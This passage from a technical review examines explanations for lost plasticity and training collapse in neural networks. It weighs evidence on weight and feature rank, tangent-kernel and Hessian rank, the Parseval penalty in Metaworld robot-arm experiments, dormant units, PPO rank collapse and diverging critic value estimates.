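Separate tests of the two limits complicate the explanation. Raising small singular values alone did about as well as no intervention. Lowering large ones alone produced strong gains, and using both limits worked better still. The researchers attribute the first result to norm growth, which reduces the effective learning rate and continues when nothing limits the large singular values. That is plausible, but it means much of the benefit in these experiments came from controlling the largest singular values, as earlier methods do.

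Muon, an optimizer that approximately equalizes the singular values of each update, did not solve the problem either. Condition numbers grew more slowly than with Adam but still grew, and adding SingularClip to Muon improved accuracy. The researchers blame Muon's numerical errors and argue that perfect equalization would prevent the imbalance, but updates with equal singular values can add up to a matrix with unequal ones. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have two equal singular values, yet their sum has singular values of 2 and 0.

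Kastner and colleagues tested SAC with layer normalization on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They compared an ordinary agent with agents that received either a reset or a clip with c = 4 every 200,000 environment steps, using ten runs per task.

| Updates per environment step | Result across the suite |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ordinary agent beat both interventions |
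| 4 | Both interventions held up better than the ordinary agent as updates increased, and clipping beat resetting |
| 8 | The same pattern continued, and c = 4 was the best clipping range tested |

At one update per step, intervention therefore hurt performance on average. In the sweep, performance kept improving as the researchers clipped less by widening the allowed range. However, the clipped agent outperformed the ordinary one on humanoid-stand, a difficult task in which agents need about 400,000 steps to earn any reward. An agent that was reset every 200,000 steps never earned any, while the clipped agent kept enough of what it had learned to succeed.

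The team also replaced the resets in BRO, a stronger agent, with clips at the same times. The version with clips performed significantly better for the first 800,000 steps, after which the two versions performed similarly. BRO makes its last reset at 750,000 steps, so the original agent may have had time to recover from it.

These results are a good reason to choose clipping over resetting when an agent updates often. They are weaker evidence that small singular values caused the agents' difficulties, because clipping changes the norm and both the largest and smallest singular values at once. Parseval regularization, which penalizes unequal singular values throughout training, is another way to test that explanation.

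On a data-center graphics processor, a full singular value decomposition took about 17 milliseconds for a 512 × 512 matrix and 51 milliseconds for a 1,024 × 1,024 one. Computing the singular values every few thousand updates therefore adds little to training time, but doing so after every update would slow training too much.

### When a dominant direction makes gradients explode

In language-model pretraining, a falling rank can have the opposite effect on gradients. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied runs in which the gradient suddenly exploded and training failed. In a small model with 24 layers, the stable rank of the weights fell sharply just beforehand. The definition of stable rank gives

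σ₁ = ‖W‖/√(stable rank).

If a matrix's Frobenius norm stays at 10 while its stable rank falls from 25 to 4, its largest singular value rises from 2 to 5. The backward pass then multiplies errors along the corresponding singular direction by 5 instead of 2.

One such layer is not enough to cause an explosion, because the next layer may weaken the direction that this one amplifies. Ren and colleagues therefore also measured alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the direction that one layer amplifies most and the direction to which the next layer responds most. Alignment rose before the failures. If every layer can amplify a signal by at least M and the alignment between neighbors is at least a, the whole network of L layers can amplify it by at least

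(aM)^L / a.

With 24 layers, M = 2 and a = 0.6, this is about 130. The bound grows exponentially with depth once aM exceeds 1.

Errors can explode and vanish in the same network. Rescaling the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1) to a norm of 2 gives (1.84, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46). Across ten perfectly aligned linear layers with this spectrum, an error along the strong direction grows about 430-fold, while errors along the other three shrink to 0.04% of their original size. The total gradient norm would be very large even though most directions received almost no signal.

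The remedy, MSign, makes all the nonzero singular values of a matrix equal every 100 steps and then restores the matrix's original norm. In tests on four language models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters, ordinary training failed every time, and MSign prevented the failure in all four while slowing training by less than 7%. In ablations on the two smaller models, applying MSign only to the attention layers was enough, but applying it only to the feedforward layers did not help.

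This is strong evidence that a concentrated spectrum in the attention layers contributed to these failures. But with the norm fixed, raising the stable rank is the same as lowering the largest singular value, so the experiment cannot show that the weak directions mattered. The researchers describe their mechanism as sufficient but not necessary, and their explanation of why stable rank keeps falling relies on strong alignment assumptions. The failures also differ from lost trainability, because an exploding run breaks down on the task it is already learning, while a network that has lost plasticity may do well until the task changes.

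### From weights to the tangent kernel

Two further accounts look beyond individual weight matrices to the network as a whole. The first uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small gradient step for one input changes the network's output for another. For a network with one output and a batch of N inputs, let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one row for each input. The kernel matrix is then

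G = JJᵀ,

with N rows and N columns. If two inputs have the same gradient, a small step cannot change their outputs separately, and the rank of G falls.

Suppose the weights move so little that J stays constant, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies the error vector r by I − ηG. After k steps, the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^k. With η = 0.01, after 1,000 steps 0.004% of the error remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, compared with 90% along one with eigenvalue 0.01.

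Prakash and colleagues use this to define a rank that depends on the time available. To shrink an error to a fraction γ of its size within K steps, an eigenvalue must be at least

ε = (1 − γ^(1/K))/η ≈ −ln γ/(ηK).

For a reduction to 0.1% with the same learning rate and number of steps, ε is about 0.69. The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues above this threshold. If much of the error on a new task lies along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, the network cannot learn the task in that number of steps. Unlike the measures of weight rank, the ε-rank depends on the matrix's scale, and it increases with the learning rate and the number of steps.

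This theory predicts a much greater slowdown than Kastner and colleagues' bound. With an eigenvalue 100 times smaller, training takes about 100 times as many steps, whereas their minimum time grows only logarithmically. The predictions differ because the tangent-kernel calculation holds J constant, while the two layers in Kastner and colleagues' model can strengthen a weak direction together. Holding J constant also prevents the kernel from deteriorating during training, so the linear theory can describe a network that has lost plasticity but cannot explain how it did so.

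### The rank of the Hessian

*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* gives the second account. It points out that sharpness describes only the direction of greatest curvature, and proposes tracking the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task. If this rank declines from one task to the next, fewer directions in weight space have useful curvature.

The tangent kernel and the Hessian are related. Let C be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The Hessian equals JᵀCJ plus a term that depends on the current errors and on the curvature of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. JᵀCJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C^(1/2)GC^(1/2), a version of the kernel weighted by the loss. Apart from the extra term, both accounts therefore involve counting the same directions, in weight space for the Hessian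 and in output space for the kernel. The extra term may matter most at the start of a new task, when errors are large and researchers take these measurements.

In image classifiers, Prakash and colleagues found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues shrank toward zero before the networks stopped learning new tasks, and that networks with a higher ε-rank at the start of a task finished it with higher accuracy. For the task with shuffled pixels, they also prove that shuffling does not change the kernel of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The new inputs alone should therefore not reduce the kernel's rank, which suggests that earlier training causes the loss of rank.

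Low curvature does not always mean slow learning, however. A loss with a constant slope has no curvature, yet gradient descent reduces it steadily. The same can happen when a two-class classifier is confidently wrong. If it assigns the correct class a probability of 0.0001, the curvature with respect to that class's logit is about 0.0001, while the gradient has a magnitude of 0.9999. A classifier may well be in this state just after its task changes.

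Remedies can also raise the Hessian's rank without making a task easier to learn. L2 regularization with a penalty of λ‖θ‖² adds 2λ to every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which lifts more of them above a fixed threshold. But the added curvature pulls the weights toward zero and doesn't help the network fit the new targets. Researchers should therefore judge trainability from the Hessian of the task loss without the penalty.

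In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Prakash and colleagues added a feature-rank penalty to L2 regularization because the rank of a layer's inputs limits the rank of an approximation to the Hessian. The penalty never worked by itself, whereas L2 regularization alone failed on only one of their four benchmarks, a long series of two-class image tasks. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly when combined with something that controls the weights. They describe their causal claim as empirical and leave a theory for reinforcement learning, where policies and value functions keep changing, to future work.

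Both matrices are inconvenient to log. The ant's actor has 96,520 parameters, so its full Hessian would have 9.3 billion entries, and researchers estimate the spectrum without building the matrix. The tangent kernel is smaller, with 2,048 rows and columns for 256 states and eight outputs, but computing it requires a separate gradient for each output in each state.

### Tangent-kernel rank in reinforcement learning

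In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the tangent-kernel account to agents that learn from stored experience. They treat each round of learning as a new fitting problem that starts from the previous solution. They argue that a sufficiently wide network with random weights has a full-rank kernel with probability 1, but that this is not guaranteed when the network starts from trained weights.

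The kernel may still have full rank when that rank is no longer guaranteed. Full algebraic rank is itself a weak guarantee, because eigenvalues can be tiny without being zero. The experiments track the share of neurons with relatively small gradients but do not measure the kernel's rank, so they do not show whether it falls.

The paper's second mechanism, which is unrelated to rank, is the shrinking share of new data in a growing replay buffer. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the buffer. If the critic had already fitted the older data perfectly and its targets did not change, the gradient at the start of the next round would shrink as 1/k. In practice, bootstrapped targets change, which adds a gradient that need not shrink at this rate. The newest episode's share also stops falling once a buffer of limited size is full.

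Wu and colleagues counter this by sampling recent experience more often, which improved aggregate scores by 13.7% to 30.1% across their experiments. Sampling older experience more often shrank the gradients and worsened performance. An agent can therefore have small gradients because of what is in its replay buffer, even if its weight matrices are in good condition.

Measurements of the kernel also depend on which states the agent visits. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's effective rank while agents alternated between grid-world rooms of different sizes. For every method, the rank changed with the size of the room, because a random walk in the larger room produced fewer distinct views. In a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task, because large shifts in the observations saturated the network's units. As with policy entropy,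 measuring on a fixed set of probe states removes the effect of changes in the states visited.

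## Testing whether an indicator is a cause: the Metaworld experiments

Most of the experiments described so far changed one indicator or only recorded several. In *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) recorded policy entropy, weight norms and weight rank while agents learned series of robot-arm tasks, then deliberately altered each one. Their main subject was a remedy that changes several properties of the weights at once, so their smaller experiments provide better evidence about causes.

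### The Parseval penalty

PPO agents commonly start with orthogonal weights. In a square matrix of this kind, the rows are perpendicular and equally long, so all the singular values are equal and no error fades on its way back through the matrix. Training soon destroys this property. To preserve it, Chung and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for every layer except the last:

λ‖WWᵀ − sI‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and s is the target for the squared length of each row. A row wᵢ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the entries of WWᵀ are the dot products between rows. The penalty is therefore equal to

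λ Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − s)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum pulls each row's length toward √s, and the right-hand sum pulls each pair of rows toward a right angle. If both sums reach zero, every singular value is √s. With the default of s = 2, a 64 × 64 matrix then has a Frobenius norm of 11.3, a stable rank of 64 and a condition number of 1.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, use nearly the same penalty with s = 1 and write it in terms of singular values. For any s, their formula becomes λ Σᵢ (σᵢ² − s)², plus a constant if the layer has more neurons than inputs. They point out that fixing only the Frobenius norm, as normalize-and-project does, fixes the average squared singular value but not the individual ones. With s = 2, for example, the singular values (√2, √2) and (2, 0) give the same norm, but their penalties are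 0 and 8λ.

The penalty is better at keeping directions strong than at reviving weak ones. Its derivative with respect to a singular value σ is 4λσ(σ² − s). Under plain gradient descent with s = 2, the penalty pushes a singular value of 3 down with a strength of 84λ, but it pushes one of 0.01 up with a strength of only 0.08λ and doesn't push one that is exactly zero.

Orthogonal layers also limit how sharply a network's output can change with its input. In the Metaworld experiments, Chung and colleagues compensated by giving each neuron a trainable output scale and offset. This helped agents trained with the penalty and hurt those trained without it. Because of the scales, the rank of W doesn't fully describe the layer. In a layer of 64 neurons, if one scale is 10 and the rest are 1, the scaled matrix has a stable rank of 1.63 even when W is perfectly orthogonal.

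### Twenty sequences of robot-arm tasks

Metaworld is a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and sliding plates. Chung and colleagues first trained their base agent on each environment for a million steps and kept the 19 in which it reached a high success rate. They then drew 20 sequences of 10 tasks, with no environment appearing twice in a sequence. The task changed every million steps, without any signal to the agent. Three seeds per sequence gave 60 runs and 600 task results for each method.

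This selection makes failures easier to interpret because a new agent can learn any of these environments in a million steps. If an agent fails at the seventh task in a sequence, its earlier training probably contributed. The failure could still come from a policy that no longer explores rather than a network that can no longer learn.

The base agent was robust policy optimization (RPO), a variant of PPO, with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) introduced RPO to keep policies from becoming too predictable. At each update, RPO shifts the mean of the agent's Gaussian policy by a random amount, here between −0.5 and 0.5.

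### How well the penalty worked

Chung and colleagues compared the Parseval penalty with layer normalization, shrink-and-perturb, and two versions of regenerative regularization, which pulls the weights back toward their initial values or their initial distribution. They scored each task by the average success rate over its million steps, so the score reflected learning speed as well as final success. Several alternatives improved on the base agent, but the Parseval penalty gave the largest improvement, and it increased running time by only 4.5%.

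The 90% confidence bands probably understate the uncertainty. Their formula treats all 600 results as independent, which gives a margin of about 5 percentage points, but the ten results from each run come from the same network. If those ten always rose and fell together, there would be only 60 independent results and the margin would be about 16 points.

The Parseval penalty also gave the largest improvements on a lunar lander, a four-legged robot and a gridworld. The gridworld is the most useful for ruling out poor exploration as the explanation. Its goal moved every 40,000 steps, but the agent received a reward at every step based on its distance from the goal, so it had little need to explore. Agents using the other methods often got stuck at a success rate of zero, while those with the penalty made progress on almost every task.

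Two other comparisons make limited capacity and inactive neurons less likely explanations. Wider networks without the penalty did no better. Concatenated rectified linear units, which Abbas and colleagues had used successfully against inactive neurons, did not help either. The penalty helped with all five activation functions that Chung and colleagues tried. Without it, only MaxMin, which preserves the size of gradients, did noticeably better than the rest.

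Later studies support the penalty but don't consistently rank the alternatives in the same order. Rosseau and colleagues trained PPO on four simplified Atari games, cycling through them 20 times with 15 million steps per visit. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn, while PPO with their version of the penalty kept performing well. A shrinking σ cannot explain the difference because these agents choose discrete actions. Preserving rank may not explain it either, because the penalty also changes the weights of inactive rectified units and can reactivate them.

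Regenerative regularization did better in *Forager* (2026), a testbed in which agents see only part of their surroundings. It completely prevented loss of plasticity in PPO, and shrink-and-perturb largely prevented it. All of those agents also had layer normalization, which may have helped.

Yuan and colleagues print the penalty without the square. In that form, its gradient does not shrink as the weights approach their target, so the same λ has a different effect than it does with the squared penalty.

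### What happened to the indicators

Without the penalty, the stable rank of the weight matrices fell quickly and settled at a low value, often below 10, whereas with the penalty it stayed near its maximum. Chung and colleagues' printed formula for stable rank mistakenly divides the sum of squared singular values by the largest singular value instead of by its square. For 64 singular values of √2, the printed formula gives 90.5, although they correctly give the answer as 64. The error seems to be only in the text, because their plotted values fit the standard definition.

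They also measured the average cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors, which is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. It stayed near zero with the penalty and rose with most of the other methods. But this average can be near zero even after a severe loss of rank. If 32 neurons have the weight vector v and the other 32 have −v, the average similarity is −0.016, yet the stable rank is 1. Logging the rank as well is therefore safer.

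In the three task sequences examined, the penalty made the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs more uniform in size, whereas the base agent had a few very large derivatives. The better agents also tended to have higher policy entropy.

The penalty therefore caused or accompanied changes in almost everything that might explain its success. The base agent's low rank is also weak evidence of damage on its own, because the rank fell early, while the agent could still learn.

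### Separating norms from angles

Chung and colleagues tested weaker versions of the penalty to find out which part of it mattered. One normalized each row before applying the penalty, so it controlled only the angles between rows. Others divided a layer's 64 neurons into groups and kept neurons perpendicular only to others in the same group. With one neuron per group, the penalty controlled only the lengths of the rows.

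| Version of the penalty | Row lengths | Angles between rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | Free | Baseline |
| Lengths only | Fixed | Free | Slightly better than the baseline |
| Angles only | Free | 90° | Better than lengths only |
| Two groups of 32 | Fixed | 90° within each group | Better than the baseline, no better than the full penalty |
| Full | Fixed | 90° | Best |

The experiment with groups comes closest to changing rank during training while holding the norm constant. With two groups, the stable rank settled near 32, apparently because both groups came to use almost the same 32 directions. It could have remained at 64 if they had used different ones. If the two sets of directions coincided exactly, the matrix would have 32 singular values of 2 and 32 of zero. Its Frobenius norm would still be 11.3, the same as with the full penalty, but its stable rank would be half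 as large.

Performance declined as the number of groups increased. Since the row lengths had the same target throughout, this is reasonably good evidence that the benefit depended on something other than the norm. It is less clear that rank itself was responsible, because more groups also allowed neurons to become more similar. And as with MSign, when the norm is fixed, the stable rank can change only if the largest singular value changes too.

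Perpendicular rows do not guarantee a high stable rank either. The singular values of a matrix with perpendicular rows are the lengths of those rows, so its stable rank can still be low if one row is much longer than the others. The version that controlled only angles did not prevent this, which may be part of the reason controlling both angles and lengths worked best.

### Starting with larger weights

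Chung and colleagues also altered the initial weights and trained new agents on single tasks, using all 19 environments with five seeds each. Performance barely changed when they increased the initial scale from √2 to as much as 8. This range covers the weight norms they typically saw during training, so the scales were large enough for the test.

This experiment shows that large weights alone don't stop a new agent from learning one of these tasks, but weight growth could still be harmful in an agent that has already learned several. Scaling up an orthogonal matrix strengthens all its directions equally, whereas training without the penalty increased the norm and concentrated it in a few directions, a combination the experiment did not test.

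The network also had no normalization layers, so the argument that larger weights reduce the effective learning rate does not apply directly. A similar test in a normalized network might give a different result.

### Starting with a lower rank

To lower the initial rank, Chung and colleagues projected each row of the weight matrix onto a random m-dimensional subspace, then rescaled it to its original length, with a small random variation. An intermediate m worked best, while some other values performed worse than a full-rank start. They had no explanation for this pattern.

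This appears to contradict the experiment with groups and the handwritten-digit test in *SingularClip*, where a lower initial rank always slowed learning. Chung and colleagues suggest that a high rank may help only if the agent keeps it throughout training, whereas this experiment changed only the initial rank.

The training settings make that plausible. The agent makes about 156,000 updates in a million steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003. A typical weight in a 64 × 64 layer starts at about 0.18, so around 600 Adam steps in a consistent direction, less than 0.4% of the updates, can change it by its own size. The gradient can also move a layer's weights out of the subspace in which they start. An agent could therefore restore a missing direction early in training if the task required it. Meanwhile, agents that start with full rank soon lose most of it. The two groups might reach similar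 ranks early in the run, in which case their final success rates would be weak evidence about the effect of low rank.

Removing rank at random also differs from losing it through learning earlier tasks. Projecting onto a random 32-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space keeps, on average, half the squared length of any given vector, so some of what the next task requires probably survives. Earlier training can be much more selective, strengthening the directions useful for old tasks and leaving those required for the next task very weak. The random-projection experiment could miss this kind of damage even if rank never recovered.

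The digit test also used random directions, so it has the same limitation. It may have given a different result because it required a perfect fit to every training image. An agent controlling a robot arm can succeed without distinguishing every state it encounters, so it may need fewer directions. The digit test is good evidence that a low-rank start can slow learning, and the Metaworld test is good evidence that it doesn't always. Neither test reproduces the weights of an agent that has already trained on several tasks.

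### Restoring the rank of trained weights

A more direct test is to change the singular values of weights that training has already shaped. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, did this by replacing each weight matrix W with

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

which keeps the singular directions but sets every singular value to 1. Of all the matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1, this one is closest to W in Frobenius norm. In practice, they approximate it with a few matrix multiplications.

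Singular values were restored once, halfway through training, in DQN agents on three Atari games known for severe loss of plasticity and in SAC agents on three simulated humanoid tasks. Every method continued from the same checkpoint and replay buffer, which removed differences due to luck earlier in training. The agents with restored singular values did better than those that continued training unchanged. On Atari, they also beat shrink-and-perturb in all three games and matched or beat agents with completely reset networks. On the humanoid tasks, shrink-and-perturb was competitive.

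This procedure gives stronger evidence about trained agents than a random low-rank start does, because it acts on the directions that earlier training weakened and, unlike a reset, adds no new random weights. But it changes the norm as well as the stable rank. A matrix with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) has a Frobenius norm of 4.36 before the procedure and 2 afterwards. Setting all four singular values to 2.18 instead would raise the stable rank from 1.19 to 4 without changing the norm. Comparing the two versions in the same agents would show how much of the benefit comes from smaller weights.

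Han and colleagues also compared their method with the Parseval penalty on image classification. Both are meant to make weights orthogonal, but the penalty acts throughout training, and networks trained with it converged more slowly, especially in two of the three combinations of network and dataset. Constantly pushing weights toward orthogonality can apparently interfere with learning the current task, even if it makes later ones easier.

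### Raising policy entropy

Agents with higher policy entropy tended to do better on Metaworld, so Chung and colleagues tested whether an entropy bonus would improve performance. In the overview of their appendix, they write that the bonus had no significant benefit and infer that entropy may have no causal link to performance. In the detailed account, however, they write that some bonus can help and that the relationship is "not entirely" causal. A large bonus clearly hurt performance, and the cautious reading is that a moderate one gave at most a modest gain.

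An entropy bonus is an imprecise test of causation because it changes the agent's objective. With a large enough bonus, the agent earns more reward by acting randomly than by completing the task. The resulting failure shows that the bonus was too large, but it doesn't show that a higher-entropy policy is useless for learning.

The base agent, RPO, may also have had little to gain from an entropy bonus. Rahman and Xue found that RPO's entropy generally rises early in training and then stays up, whereas ordinary PPO's declines. When they added bonuses to ordinary PPO, a coefficient of 0.01 helped in some environments, but coefficients of 0.05 and above made entropy grow without limit and usually hurt performance.

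Grieco and colleagues got a much clearer benefit by controlling σ directly in ordinary PPO, both when they matched its schedule to a successful agent's and when they reset it after a change of task. Their results are compatible with those of Chung and colleagues, because raising entropy should help an agent whose policy has become too narrow but do little for one whose policy is already wide enough.

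Chung and colleagues suggest that high entropy is a side effect of success. Agents may be more uncertain in unfamiliar states, and better agents reach more of these states, which would raise their average entropy. This is a reasonable explanation for a policy whose entropy varies from state to state, such as the one in their gridworld. One test would be to measure entropy on a fixed set of states, where the difference between good and bad agents should mostly disappear if the explanation is right.

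The explanation probably does not apply to the robot arm. Chung and colleagues built their agents on CleanRL, a reinforcement learning library. In its standard RPO agent, σ is a set of trainable numbers, one for each action dimension, and does not depend on the state. If they kept that design, the policy had the same entropy in every state, so reaching new states could not have raised the average entropy. The higher entropy must then have come from a larger σ, which could have contributed to the better performance. A direct test would be to train an agent without the Parseval penalty and set its σ throughout training to the values from an agent trained with the penalty.

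## Telling rank loss apart from diverging value estimates

The Metaworld experiments measured the rank of the weights, but most studies of rank in reinforcement learning measure feature rank, the rank of a layer's outputs over a batch of states. When feature rank is very low, the network represents many different states in nearly the same way, which makes it hard for the output layer to produce different values or actions for them. In critics, feature rank often falls in the same runs where value estimates grow far beyond any return the agent could earn. The two problems may need different remedies, so it matters whether someone reading the logs can tell them apart.

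### Why bootstrapping could lower feature rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew attention to falling feature rank in value-based agents. They measured the threshold rank (with δ = 0.01) of the last hidden layer, which had 512 units. When DQN learned Atari games offline (from a fixed dataset), the rank often ended between 20 and 100. It also fell when agents collected their own data, and fell further with more updates per environment step. Returns usually fell along with rank.

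The researchers changed parts of the training procedure to test whether bootstrapping caused the rank collapse. Rank still collapsed when they reinitialized the network before each round of fitting, so damage carried over in the weights cannot be the whole explanation. It also collapsed when they kept the policy fixed. It did not collapse when the network learned from the sums of rewards that followed each action instead of from its own predictions.

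Their explanation is that each round of fitting loses some detail, and the next round starts from targets that already lack it. Suppose one round preserves 99% of a strong component of the value function and 50% of a weak one. A network that kept refitting its own predictions would retain 90% of the strong component after ten rounds, but only 0.1% of the weak one. Rewards limit the loss because every new target includes them again. In the simplest case of the paper's kernel model, a component's contribution approaches

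1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s),

where s is the fraction that survives a round, including the effect of discounting. With s = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the sums are 100 and 2. The weak component ends up 50 times smaller than the strong one but does not vanish.

A second model, a deep network without activation functions, suggests that the features themselves should lose rank near a solution. Large singular values grow faster than small ones during each fit, which lowers the rank, and the new targets there do little to raise it again. This argument considerably simplifies gradient descent by treating it as if it included an explicit penalty on rank.

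Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value of the features minus the square of the smallest. With the penalty, offline DQN improved on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The researchers say the penalty treats a symptom. It also shrinks the largest singular value, which could limit the value estimates, so the offline improvement does not show that low rank caused the poor performance.

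### When rank stops predicting performance

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested the link on a much wider range of offline agents. Among agents trained with one algorithm, one small batch size and a few learning rates, those with higher feature rank got higher returns on Atari. When they added other models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank did as well as the best agents in the first comparison, and some with high rank did badly.

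Part of the reason is that rank can fall twice. Early in training, it dropped within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learned simple behavior. This drop was harmless, and rank rose again as the agent learned more complex behavior. In some runs rank later collapsed, often to 1, and performance usually collapsed too. Only this second drop came with many dead rectified units. Dead units limit rank, since a layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones cannot have a feature rank above 12. A single low reading is therefore not enough to tell an agent that has barely begun to learn from one that is failing. In a sweep of 12 learning rates, final rank was low at both ends because the slowest agents were still in the early stage and the fastest had reached the late collapse.

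Across 256 configurations on two games, rank correlated strongly with returns in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks.

Raising the rank did not reliably help either. An auxiliary loss that taught the network to recognize altered versions of the same image prevented rank collapse when its weight was large, but returns got worse. Agents that imitated the actions in the dataset had much higher feature rank than DQN but lower returns. These agents also lost rank when the learning rate was large enough, even though they do no bootstrapping. Bootstrapping therefore cannot be the only cause of rank loss, although it may still be an important one.

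Gulcehre and colleagues also used the measurements to choose a learning rate without testing the agents in the game. Whether rank or dead units worked better depended on how long the agents had trained. After 2 million updates, choosing the learning rate with the highest rank gave an average regret (shortfall from the best choice) of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, the average regret was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units.

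### Dormant units as a diagnostic

Counting only units with an output of exactly zero misses those that have nearly stopped responding. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each unit a score:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|),

where hᵢ is the unit's output, H is the number of units in the layer and the averages run over a batch of inputs. A score of 1 is average for the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0 or 0.1.

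The share of dormant units rose steadily in DQN, and faster with more updates per environment step. Moving targets seem to be the main reason. In an image classifier, dormancy fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them. In agents learning from a fixed dataset, dormancy rose with bootstrapped targets and fell with fixed random ones.

Removing the dormant units during training left DQN's performance unchanged, so they were contributing almost nothing to the task, though they might still matter for the next one. Sokar and colleagues took a network with many dormant units and trained it to copy a successful agent. The network's performance got worse over time, while a newly initialized network kept improving. This is evidence that the old network was less trainable, but the dormant units may not be the cause, because the network also kept everything else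 from its earlier training, including its weight norms. Better evidence comes from reinitializing only the dormant units, which let DQN benefit from more frequent updates instead of collapsing.

The score misses two problems. It is relative to the layer's average, so it does not change if every unit's output shrinks a thousandfold. It is also high for a tanh unit stuck at 1 for every input, although that unit carries no information. For tanh units, it is better to check whether the output varies between states.

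### Rank collapse in PPO

Clipping in PPO is meant to keep each new policy close to the last, which should guard against sudden failure. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) investigated why this safeguard does not always work. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with separate actor and critic networks, no normalization layers and five seeds per setting, and varied how many times PPO reused each batch.

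The inputs to the activation functions in the actor's last hidden layer grew in every environment. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight combinations of robot and activation function. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. Reusing each batch more times made the collapse happen earlier.

In the game Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the actor collapsed. In most environments, the critic's rank fell only after the actor had started to fail and rewards had become rarer. Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, was an exception: the critic's rank collapsed first. Anyone who logs only the critic can therefore miss the problem until the agent has failed.

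Policy entropy did not reveal the collapse either. It was high because almost every unit in the actor's last hidden layer had died and the output depended only on constant bias terms. The policy chose actions nearly at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Measuring how much the action probabilities vary between states would have shown this.

Clipping acts on each state separately, but updates for one state also change the policy in others. Suppose the last hidden layer has only one live unit, which outputs 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the same action turns out well in both states. With a clipping limit of 20%, a state's own updates stop once the action's probability there reaches 0.6. State y reaches 0.6 first, but the updates for x change the same output weights and continue until x reaches 0.6 too. By then,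 the probability in y is 0.77, an increase of 54%. If the features of the two states were perpendicular, updating the output weights for x would leave y unchanged.

The measurements fit this mechanism near collapse. In Phoenix, probability ratios fell furthest below the clipping limit when feature rank was very low, but they did not correlate significantly with rank while it was high. After a complete collapse, the ratios returned to the permitted range because the policy had almost stopped changing, so a clipping log can look normal even when the agent can no longer recover.

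To test whether controlling the features helps, Moalla and colleagues penalized the squared change in the inputs to the activation functions since PPO collected the batch. Feature rank rose, fewer units died and the policy exceeded the clipping limits less. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, performance no longer collapsed in any of the 15 runs per game. This is good evidence that restraining feature changes prevents the collapse, but it does not isolate the effect of rank, since the penalty also limits how far each update can move the policy.

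Two other interventions suggest that rank is less decisive. Resetting Adam's running averages, or making one of them adapt faster, raised feature rank on Atari but did not prevent collapse. Sharing layers between the actor and critic reduced the highest ranks in Phoenix and NameThisGame, yet the agents avoided the worst collapses. In those games, agents could evidently perform well with a moderately low rank, and failures were concentrated at ranks below ten.

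### Value estimates that diverge

A critic can also fail because its predictions grow without limit. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) gave SAC 1,000 random samples from a simple task and made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates before collecting more data. The critic's value predictions diverged even on its training data. Earlier work had attributed such failures to overfitting, but an overfitted critic should predict the values of its training data well.

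The divergence probably starts when the actor chooses actions that are missing from the data. If the critic overestimates the value of one of these actions, that overestimate becomes part of its next training target. Adam's running averages may then help the error spread. When the researchers trained the actor to stay close to the recorded actions, the values diverged much less, though they still grew too large.

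An easy way to check whether value estimates are plausible is to compare them with the maximum possible return. If rewards never exceed 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An average prediction of 10,000 must then be wrong, whatever the rank of the features. SAC's entropy bonus changes this limit, but rarely by enough to matter when values diverge.

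After the initial updates, some agents learned again once new data had corrected their inflated values. In others, the estimates fell from very high to very low, and the features lost rank at the same time. Some of these agents recovered their rank, but others did not. Low rank can therefore appear after value estimates diverge.

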